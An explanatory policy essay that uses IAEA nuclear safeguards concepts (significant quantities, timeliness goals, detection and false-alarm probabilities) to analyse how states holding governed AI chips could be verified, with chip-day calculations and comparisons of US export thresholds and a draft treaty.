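# Nuclear safeguards detection goals as a model for securing AI chips against states

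## What safeguards promise and why chips held by states pose a similar problem

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that states keep their commitments about how they use nuclear material. Most of those commitments come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards.

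Under safeguards, the party that might cheat is the government of the country being inspected. It owns or licenses the building, controls the guards, and keeps the records that the inspectors check. It can also plan over many years and pay for things that no thief could afford. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives the example of Israel, which never joined the treaty and for years hid a plutonium separation plant underneath its Dimona reactor. A writer for the IAEA called the agency an "impartial international auditor", which is a fair comparison as long as one remembers that the agency works on the premises of a sovereign state.

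AI chips raise the same difficulty. Several proposals would let a state hold large numbers of advanced AI processors on condition that it keeps them in known places or uses them only in agreed ways. The chips would then sit in that state's data centres, protected by its own guards, for as long as they last. Anyone who wants to hold the state to the condition has to decide what to aim for, and the IAEA has half a century of experience with aiming to detect violations rather than prevent them.

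### The objective in the model agreement

Paragraph 28 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), cited as INFCIRC/153, defines the objective of safeguards. The document is the model for the agreements that non-nuclear-weapon states sign under the NPT. As Cochran quotes it, the objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown", and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

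The phrase "significant quantities" in that wording sets a minimum, so inspectors do not have to account for every gram. "Timely" sets a deadline, which depends on what a state could do with the material in the meantime. Because the wording includes unknown purposes, the IAEA need not show that anyone has built a bomb or started on one, only that material has left peaceful use and the state cannot account for it. Safeguards deter diversion through the risk of getting caught, but the state remains physically able to take the material at any time.

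The treaty itself is more ambitious, since its Article III requires safeguards "with a view to preventing diversion". The model agreement turned that political aim into detecting diversion, a technical task that inspectors could do.

The IAEA (2022) states in its *Safeguards Glossary* that it is "not possible to provide absolute assurance" and that it seeks to give credible assurances instead, which it publishes as yearly conclusions about individual states. It calls the deterrent effect of safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable", though the effect may be expected to increase as the agency's ability to detect improves.

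The IAEA can plan for a certain chance of detection and check afterwards whether its inspectors did the planned work, but it cannot say how much that chance deters a government. This limit matters for anyone who borrows the model. Raising the chance of catching a diversion from 50% to 90% presumably makes a government more reluctant to attempt one, but nobody has quantified the effect, which must depend on what the government expects to happen once it is caught.

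### Four numbers from 1977

INFCIRC/153 did not define its own key terms. How much is significant, and how soon is timely? The job of answering fell to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, or SAGSI, a panel of technical experts that has advised the IAEA's Director General since 1975, according to *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014). SAGSI found four terms in the objective, some explicit and some only implied, that needed a number, and in 1977 it submitted estimates for all four:

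- the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which one cannot exclude the making of a nuclear explosive;
- the detection time, the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery;
- the detection probability, the chance that checks reveal a diversion that has happened;
- the false alarm probability, the chance that checks indicate a loss when there was none.

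A claim that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a diversion is meaningless unless we also know how much material is missing and how long they have had to look. Large losses are easier to find than small ones, and inspectors who keep counting will eventually find almost any loss.

Paragraph 28 has no phrase for the false alarm probability, and newcomers to the subject tend to leave it out. Without a limit on false alarms, the other goals are trivial to meet, because an inspector who reports a diversion after every visit will never miss one. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency makes 1,000 independent checks a year, one of which involves a real diversion, and that each check has a 90% chance of catching a real case and a 1% chance of a false alarm. The agency should then expect about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so roughly eleven out of twelve alarms would point at an innocent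 government. It would have to spend heavily on following up alarms, or its members would learn to ignore them. The same arithmetic would apply to chips, which break down, lose their network connection and are sent for repair without anyone cheating.

Cochran reports that SAGSI offered its figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, explicitly not as requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The figures later entered the agency's glossary. Because they are guidelines, a missed goal is a shortfall in the agency's performance and does not put the inspected state in breach of any obligation.

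Cochran argued in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the IAEA's goals required. He also disputed several of the goal values, in some cases by a large factor. This suggests that non-binding goals are weak to some extent, but Cochran could make these criticisms only because the IAEA had published specific figures. He could not have measured inspections against a promise of "robust verification" that gave no amount or deadline.

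### Governed chips and the two violations

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built to do many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of such operations. Data centres mount accelerators in servers and link them with fast networks, and the largest run hundreds of thousands at one site. A *governed* AI chip is an accelerator whose location, use or operation is restricted by an agreement or an export condition, with some technical means of checking that the restriction holds.

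A location check is the simplest restriction to explain. The chip holds a secret key, and a trusted server at a known address sends it a random challenge, which the chip must sign with the key and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip is at most $d = 200 \times t/2$ kilometres away along the cable. A reply within 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Network congestion can make the chip look farther away than it is, but it can't make it look nearer. In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips sold abroad.

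Other proposals go further and control or record what the chip does. Under a licensing scheme, the chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid permit, which an outside authority signs for a fixed period or amount of work. If the authority stops renewing the permit, the chip slows down or stops. With usage reports, the chip or an attached device keeps signed records of the chip's activity, such as how long it ran and how much data it exchanged with neighbouring chips, and a verifier compares those records with the state's declarations.

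A state that wants to escape these restrictions can move chips out of the declared site, which is the data centre it has reported and opened to verification. Or it can alter the chips in place so that the restrictions stop working, by extracting the key, disabling the permit check, or feeding the reporting device false data.

The IAEA tries to detect three things in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and each has a rough counterpart for AI chips.

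| What the IAEA tries to detect | Counterpart for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Diversion of declared material from declared facilities | Chips leave a declared data centre |
| Undeclared production or processing at declared facilities | Chips stay in place, but the state has altered them or runs forbidden work on them |
| Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Chips and data centres that the state never reported |

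The IAEA's example for the middle row is a reactor under safeguards where the operator secretly adds uranium targets, irradiates them and removes them with plutonium inside. All the declared fuel is still there, so an inspector who only counts it will find nothing wrong. Such an inspector would also miss an altered chip, because its serial number is correct and the rack is full.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a governed chip would contain some of the equipment used to verify it. Plutonium has no built-in lock and cannot report on itself, so every check relies on external measurements, seals and cameras that the IAEA controls or at least examines. Built-in verification could spare inspectors many trips, but it also leaves some of the equipment in the inspected state's possession all year, and each of the two violations then makes the other easier. Once a state has copied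 the key out of a chip, a small computer in the declared building can answer the location challenges while the chip runs on another continent.

Making a chip's restrictions expensive to remove is not enough to stop a state, even if the cost estimate is accurate, although much commercial security relies on this approach. If an H100 costs $30,000 and removing its restrictions costs $50,000, no reseller will bother, because he can buy an unrestricted chip for less. A state bound by an agreement may have no open market in which to buy unrestricted chips, so it compares the cost of the attack with the value of the forbidden computation. Unlocking 10,000 chips at $50,000 each would cost $500 million, which a large military programme can find. Similarly, governments do not build secret enrichment plants to get cheap uranium. The cost per chip may also fall with scale. Suppose a laboratory needs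 $200 million to develop a method and then $2,000 to apply it to each chip (both figures are invented). The first chip costs the state just over $200 million, but the average falls to $22,000 over 10,000 chips, which is already below the price of the chip, and to $4,000 over 100,000. A designer can keep the cost of each further chip high by giving every chip its own key, so that success on one chip opens no other. This is worth doing, but against a determined government it mostly causes delay and requires a larger operation that is harder to hide, both of which help only if someone is looking for the attack.

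### Proposals for an IAEA-type body for AI

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA has had prominent backers since 2023. In May of that year Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably eventually need something like an IAEA that could inspect systems and require audits above some threshold of capability or computing power. A month later the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he would favour such an agency and that only member states could create it. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, proposed a more detailed plan. Their draft agreement, built around the United States and China, would cap the scale of AI training and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

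Official talks between those two countries are a long way from this. The "nuclear-style safeguards" in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, from September 2026, are rules of conduct. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University want red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents the US and Chinese perspectives side by side. None of the reported measures includes inspectors or a register of chips, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

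MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the US-China dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation or discussion of export controls. Since export controls are one of the two legal bases that chip checks could have, their advice would rule out discussing governed chips in that forum.

A further obstacle, which the phrase "an IAEA for AI" tends to obscure, is that the IAEA's comprehensive agreements do not bind the United States or China. These agreements cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, and they bind the states that gave up nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the other three nuclear-weapon states instead have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which, as the IAEA explains, the state lists eligible facilities and the agency selects from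 the list. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 about these five states covered only the selected facilities. The agency found that the nuclear material there had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements permit.

Even comprehensive safeguards agreements allow some military uses of nuclear material. A state may remove material from safeguards for a purpose that its undertakings do not forbid, such as fuelling submarine reactors, under an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the exemption. Governments that run military and intelligence data centres on the same accelerators as other users would probably ask for a similar clause. A chip agreement that granted it would have to include a way to track which chips had been exempted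 and whether they returned to monitoring.

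## Significant quantities, in plutonium and in chips

The significant quantity comes first among SAGSI's four numbers because the other three depend on it. A chip agreement would need an equivalent number.

### The IAEA's values

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, reproduces the current values from the agency's 2022 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
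| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a chain reaction going, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls the materials in the first three rows "direct use" because a state could make a weapon from them without enriching them or putting them in a reactor. The figures for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so 25 kg corresponds to about 27 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment, or 125 kg at 20%.

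People often confuse significant quantities with critical masses. A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, and it depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings. For a bare metal sphere, it is roughly 10 kg of plutonium-239 or roughly 50 kg of uranium-235. A shell that reflects neutrons back into the sphere lowers both figures, and squeezing the metal to twice its normal density cuts them to a quarter, so a weapon can work with much less than a bare critical mass. But a state unavoidably loses some material when converting, casting and machining it, and the IAEA's values allow for those losses. Moore also rejects two common descriptions of the significant quantity, the amount in one Nagasaki-type bomb and the minimum for any bomb, because neither matches the agency's definition.

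The value for low-enriched uranium is more lenient than it looks. Cochran gives the example of 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and so counts as one significant quantity. Enriching it further to 93.5% would yield 79 to 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or about three significant quantities by the IAEA's measure for highly enriched uranium. The state would still need an enrichment plant and time to run it, and the IAEA accounts for this when it sets its deadlines.

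### Are the values eight times too high?

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the US environmental organisation where Cochran worked, called the values for direct-use plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible and proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight. Its estimates of how many kilograms of material a pure fission weapon needs depend on the explosive yield and the designers' skill. The Nagasaki bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

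| Yield | Plutonium: low skill | Medium | High | Highly enriched uranium: low skill | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 kilotons | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 kilotons | 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 kilotons | 6 | 3.5 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 5 |

In this table, the factor of eight applies only to highly skilled designers who settle for a yield of one kiloton. For them, the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is eight times the NRDC's figure, and its 25 kg of uranium-235 is about ten times. For low-skilled designers who want 20 kilotons, the ratios are only 1.3 and 1.6, and processing losses could account for much of that gap. A government building its first weapon might well start nearer the low-skill columns, although some states under safeguards have nuclear industries that could do better. For medium-skilled designers who want 20 kilotons,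 the IAEA's plutonium value is slightly more than twice the NRDC's estimate. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, close to that estimate, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

Defenders of the IAEA's values usually describe them as a planning convention. The agency uses them to decide how often to inspect and how much to check, and nobody there needs to believe that 7 kg of plutonium is harmless. The IAEA notes that its glossary has no legal status, and a state that diverts 4 kg breaks its undertakings just as one that diverts 8 kg does. Lowering the number would also cost money. Moore estimates that a value of 4 kg for plutonium would require the agency to inspect about twice as often. He describes the agency as chronically underfunded, so any change becomes a political fight among its members.

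This explains why the IAEA keeps its numbers but doesn't justify them. If 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, inspectors who plan around a loss of 8 kg are less likely to catch the diversion of a bomb's worth than their stated goal suggests. Whoever writes a chip agreement should expect the same pressure, because the people who set the quantity also set the inspection budget.

### Counting in chip-days

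Nobody has yet had to set a significant quantity for chips. One way to derive it is to take an amount of computation that an agreement would forbid outside declared sites and calculate how many chips could perform it. Computation is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of unpublished models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The examples below use $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$.

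An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In a real training run it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so assume that it achieves 40% of its peak speed. In one day it then delivers

$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.46 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

That is one chip-day. Dividing $10^{25}$ by it gives about 289,000 chip-days, which a state could collect by running many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer.

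| Time available | H100s for $10^{25}$ operations | H100s for $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 790 | 7,900 |

The result is sensitive to the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Each chip then delivers 2.5 times as much per day, and 320 chips would finish the $10^{25}$ run within a year. The calculation also assumes that fast links let the chips work together efficiently. A state that had to spread its stolen chips over many small rooms would need more of them.

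The quantities in the nuclear table do not depend on time. Eight kilograms of plutonium left in a vault for ten years is still 8 kg, and a weapon uses it once, whereas a chip yields computation for as long as it runs. Even 100 H100s would complete $10^{25}$ operations in about eight years, if they lasted that long, though the result might no longer be useful. The number of missing chips that matters therefore depends on how long they can run. An inspectorate that counts chips once a year has to worry about a loss of 790, because the state could take them just after one count and finish the run before the next. With monthly counts, the figure rises to about 9,600. These figures assume that the chips stop running once the loss is discovered. If they keep running while governments argue about how to respond, that time has to be added to the interval between counts.

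### Which part of the nuclear industry resembles a chip?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the nuclear regime as a widely used reference point for controlling AI hardware, with chips usually taking the place of uranium. It also points out an important difference. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can pick it up at a border, while chips emit no radiation. This makes a crate of diverted H100s hard to tell apart from any other crate of electronics.

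For setting a quantity, though, the centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, is a better counterpart to the chip. Cochran quotes an analysis by Marvin Miller that implies a plant of about 1,000 second-generation centrifuges could produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. Producing the same amount in a month would take about 12,000 centrifuges. Analysts of enrichment plants therefore already use machine-years, much like the chip-days in the table above.

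The starting material matters in both cases. A secret enrichment plant can be much smaller if its operators feed it low-enriched uranium instead of natural uranium, because much of the enrichment work is already done. Similarly, a state that wants a capable model does not have to train one from scratch, because developers have publicly released the trained weights of many models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training took more than $10^{24}$ operations. They therefore set a limit of $10^{23}$ operations on further training of existing models, lower than the $10^{24}$ they set for new models. At the rate used above, $10^{23}$ operations take only about 2,900 chip-days, or 96 H100s for a month. If an agreement covered modified copies of published models, inspectors would have to look for very small losses of chips.

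### Chips to use and chips to study

All these figures concern the *use quantity*, the number of chips worth taking for the work they can do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) contains one of the few published assumptions about it, that a violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. That many H100s at 40% utilisation would deliver between $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations over that year, so the assumption fits an agreement aimed only at very large training runs.

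A state may also take chips to learn how to defeat their restrictions. Its engineers might grind some down layer by layer to read the circuits, disturb others with lasers or voltage pulses, and ruin many of them. Once they find a method that works on other chips of the same design, they can apply it to chips that never left the declared site. The number of chips they need to find such a method is the *study quantity*. There seems to be no published estimate of it, but it must be far smaller than the use quantity. If a laboratory used up 50 chips (an invented figure), that would be about half a percent of the 9,600 in the table.

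Ordinary losses could hide a theft of that size. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 chips and 1% fail every year. The operator then discards 1,000 chips a year, and 50 working ones could leave with the scrap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sensibly requires owners to treat broken chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction, and it bars them from salvaging parts without permission. But it also lets anyone keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the declared facilities. A government could get 50 chips for its laboratory from four such owners without taking any from a monitored site.

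The cost of accounting for chips tightly enough to keep any laboratory from obtaining a few dozen would be hard to justify. The designers of the restrictions should instead assume that the state has as many sample chips as it wants, which is one more reason to give every chip its own key. This problem doesn't arise with plutonium, because stealing one gram doesn't help anyone learn how to steal more. The closest nuclear counterpart is a container seal, which a state can take apart to learn how to open others.

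### Better algorithms shrink the quantity

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation required falls about threefold each year. Ho and colleagues gave a wide range, from a halving every 14 months to one every 5 months, or yearly gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Their data end in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, so the current rate could lie outside that range. The table starts from a use quantity of 10,000 chips and adds a sixfold yearly gain as a fast case.

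| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5,600 | 3,100 | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 6 times | 1,700 | 280 | 46 |

After two years, a threefold yearly gain would mean looking for 1,100 missing chips, while a sixfold yearly gain would mean looking for 280. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

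Weapon designers have improved too, but within much narrower limits. In the NRDC's table, going from low to high skill cuts the plutonium needed for a one-kiloton weapon from 3 kg to 1 kg. Average algorithmic progress achieves the same threefold reduction every year, so a fixed number for chips would go out of date much faster than one for plutonium. The IAEA has kept the same values for enriched uranium since its first glossary in 1980, and its members find it hard to discuss even halving the plutonium value. A chip inspectorate would have to make a larger cut every year, and after each cut it would have to look for a smaller loss among the same stock of chips.

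One answer is to give an agency the power to adjust the number. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower its limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council. Either government could therefore block the yearly reduction, and the one with more unmonitored chips would have a reason to.

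Scher and colleagues also want to slow the decline in the number of chips needed by prohibiting research that makes frontier AI more efficient. They consider such a ban regrettable but necessary, since otherwise even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. If efficiency continues to improve threefold each year, a violation that requires 10,000 chips would require only 16 just under six years later, few enough to fit within a cluster that their draft leaves unmonitored. It is less clear whether states could verify a ban on research than whether they could count chips.

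### Thresholds in rules and drafts

Governments and researchers have already put several chip quantities into rules and proposals. US export rules usually express these quantities in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about $989 \times 16$, or 15,800.

The newest of these rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which the agency did not convert into a number of chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that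 it equals 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading one customer's work over connected sites.

The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives a default allocation of 790 million TPP for each country in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

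A draft rule came between the two, but US officials withdrew it on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* carried Reuters' account of its tiers. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have qualified for an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software to stop them from joining a larger cluster. Purchases of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits from US officials. Above that, the buyer's government might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the lowest tier reportedly counted GB300s, Nvidia's newest type at the time, or chips of equal capacity. By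 TPP, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,400 H100s, so a threshold needs a unit such as the H100-equivalent and not just a number of chips.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Time for $10^{25}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 50 years |
| US rule of November 2026, computing supplied to covered companies | 12 million TPP | 758 | 380 days |
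| AI Diffusion Rule, per customer and year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 170 days |
| US draft of March 2026, lowest tier | 1,000 GB300s | 3,400 | 85 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule, per country | 790 million TPP | 49,900 | 6 days |

The last column uses the same 40% utilisation as before. The November threshold is close to the 790 chips that would complete $10^{25}$ operations in a year, which may be a coincidence. The threshold limits capacity but not how long a customer may use it. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay below the threshold and still obtain about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

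The quantities differ by a factor of about 3,000 partly because they serve different purposes. Most are thresholds for requiring an export licence. The draft treaty's 16-chip threshold determines when an owner must bring a cluster into a declared facility. Neither kind of threshold is a significant quantity, which is the size of loss from the declared stock that inspectors must be able to detect. Nuclear safeguards also use different quantities for exemption and detection. INFCIRC/153 allows a state to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium from safeguards, while inspectors plan around losses of eight kilograms. However, the nuclear exemption limits the total for the whole state, whereas the draft treaty limits the size of each cluster and forbids owners to combine them. Under the treaty, 600 lawful owners could together hold 9,600 unmonitored chips, enough for the one-month run if a government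 were able to commandeer them.

### Does AI have a threshold at all?

One may object that a state needs a certain amount of plutonium to build a weapon, whereas every extra chip helps and no particular number separates safety from danger. A state that diverts 9,000 chips instead of the 9,600 listed in the table would finish its training run two days later or end up with a slightly weaker model. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They would prefer to limit the abilities themselves, but they base the limits on computation because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

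The contrast between plutonium and chips is weaker than it sounds, because the plutonium number isn't a physical threshold either. The NRDC's estimates run from 1 kg to 6 kg depending on skill and yield, and the IAEA chose 8 kg as a round figure for planning. Arms control has also limited quantities that have no natural threshold. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, although a test of 151 kilotons is hardly more useful than one of 149. The governments needed a limit they could check, and they could agree on one without believing that anything changed at exactly 150 kilotons. Chip inspectors need a number for the same reason.

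Still, the objection is partly right. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of plutonium, so a state that steals 100 grams gains very little until it steals more. A small theft of chips can be useful immediately, particularly if the state uses them to run a model it already has. Training is done in large projects, and a run that stops halfway leaves a weaker model. But when a state runs a finished model, twice as many chips do about twice as much work, whether the work is writing software or attacking foreign networks. Negotiators worried about this kind of use would therefore have no obvious place to set a threshold in chip-days.

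It would therefore be better to publish detection goals for several sizes of chip loss, say 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and accept a lower probability of detection for the smaller ones. The withdrawn US draft of March 2026 similarly attached heavier conditions to larger purchases. Publishing several goals would also show governments the risk of detection for a small diversion, which they would have to guess if there were only one goal.

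The right significant quantity for chips depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is a fixed capability, such as designing a biological weapon, the quantity falls every year as algorithms improve. If governments mainly fear that a rival will overtake them, the quantity depends on how much computing power everyone else is using, and it could rise as the leading developers build larger data centres. A loss of 3,200 chips is small relative to a lawful fleet of 100,000, but it would matter a great deal if the agreement kept the other 96,800 from training large models, because only the missing chips could then be used to train them.

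## Timeliness goals and the time a cheating state needs

A state that has just taken a significant quantity of plutonium still has to turn it into metal parts and fit them into a device before it has a weapon. If inspectors discover the loss before then, other governments have some chance to stop the state. The IAEA therefore bases the interval between its inspections on an estimate of how long the remaining work takes.

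### From material form to inspection interval

The IAEA calls this estimate the conversion time, and it depends on the material's starting form. Metal needs only casting and machining, while an oxide needs a chemical step first. Irradiated fuel needs reprocessing, which means dissolving it to separate the plutonium, and the fuel is so radioactive that the state has to do this behind heavy shielding. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the conversion times below, together with a timeliness goal for each category of material.

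| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The timeliness goals apply to an *abrupt* diversion, in which the state takes a significant quantity within a short time. If it takes small amounts over many months, inspectors look for the loss in the yearly balance of the material that entered and left the plant.

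For all the conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has prepared everything else: its secret workshops exist, its engineers have practised on dummy components made of a substitute metal, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are built and tested. The times also exclude final assembly and transport to the workshop. The IAEA (2014) told its Board of Governors that it had set the goals this way because it could not rule out that a state had the necessary capability.

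How quickly a state could extract plutonium from irradiated fuel depends heavily on whether it has already built a reprocessing plant. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a crude plant would take four to six months to build and would yield its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. A state that began building only after taking the fuel would therefore need around half a year, while one that had finished the plant beforehand would need a few weeks at most. Inspectors at the fuel store can't tell whether a state already has a plant, so the IAEA assumes that it does.

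The IAEA relaxes its timeliness goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, a finding it calls the *broader conclusion*. A state with no secret plants would have to build them first, so inspectors have more time.

### Too long and too short

Cochran tested the shortest conversion time against the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kg of highly enriched uranium by 14 July 1945, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained. The last finished components left Albuquerque by plane on the morning of 26 July. Allowing two days to ship the metal to Los Alamos, he concluded that the laboratory had made these components in nine days or less.

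The test supports the IAEA's figure of 7–10 days, but only indirectly. It relies on an estimate of the plants' output and covers only the last components, since Los Alamos had been receiving metal in batches for about a year. On the other hand, a modern implosion design would need just one or two components, and today's engineers have better machine tools.

If conversion takes 7–10 days, a goal of one month for metal is puzzling, because the IAEA's own definition in 2001 was that the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish weapon components almost three weeks before the next inspection. Cochran proposed setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion range, or about a week for metal.

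He also argued that both periods are far too short for diplomacy. Within ten days the IAEA's staff could not even write their report, let alone have the Board of Governors take it to the UN Security Council. More frequent inspections would not solve this, because a state that needs ten days would still finish ten days after the theft, even if inspectors noticed it within the hour. Cochran therefore concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Many governments with civilian plutonium programmes would reject this conclusion, but it follows from his premise that detection should leave time to stop the weapon.

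His criticism also applies to the materials in the table that take longer to convert. A plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, and the measurements can be off by 0.5 to 1%, or 4 to 8 kg. A state with such a plant could hide the theft of up to one significant quantity a year within the measurement error. Since the stolen plutonium would already be separated from the fuel, converting it would take weeks instead of months.

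For low-enriched uranium, the time depends on the state's enrichment capacity. Suppose the operators of the 1,000-centrifuge plant described earlier fed it reactor fuel at 4% enrichment and accepted more waste. By Cochran's figures, they would need only a sixth of the enrichment work and could make a significant quantity in about two months instead of a year. That is shorter than the lower end of the IAEA's range and far shorter than its one-year goal.

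### What inspectors use now

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA kept the conversion times but redefined detection time. The term used to mean the longest acceptable delay. It now means an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a path to a weapon, such as the time from the diversion until the end of the path. The section on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals, although it still describes a "timeliness component" of inspections.

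The new definition reflects a change in how the IAEA plans safeguards. The agency used to apply one set of rules, the Safeguards Criteria, to every facility of a given type. It now draws up an approach for each state by working out the technically plausible paths to a weapon and deciding how much effort to devote to detecting each step. A path might consist of diverting spent fuel, reprocessing it in secret and converting the plutonium to metal, and inspectors could catch the state at any of these steps. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, the agency had prepared such approaches for 133 states with comprehensive agreements by the end of 2022.

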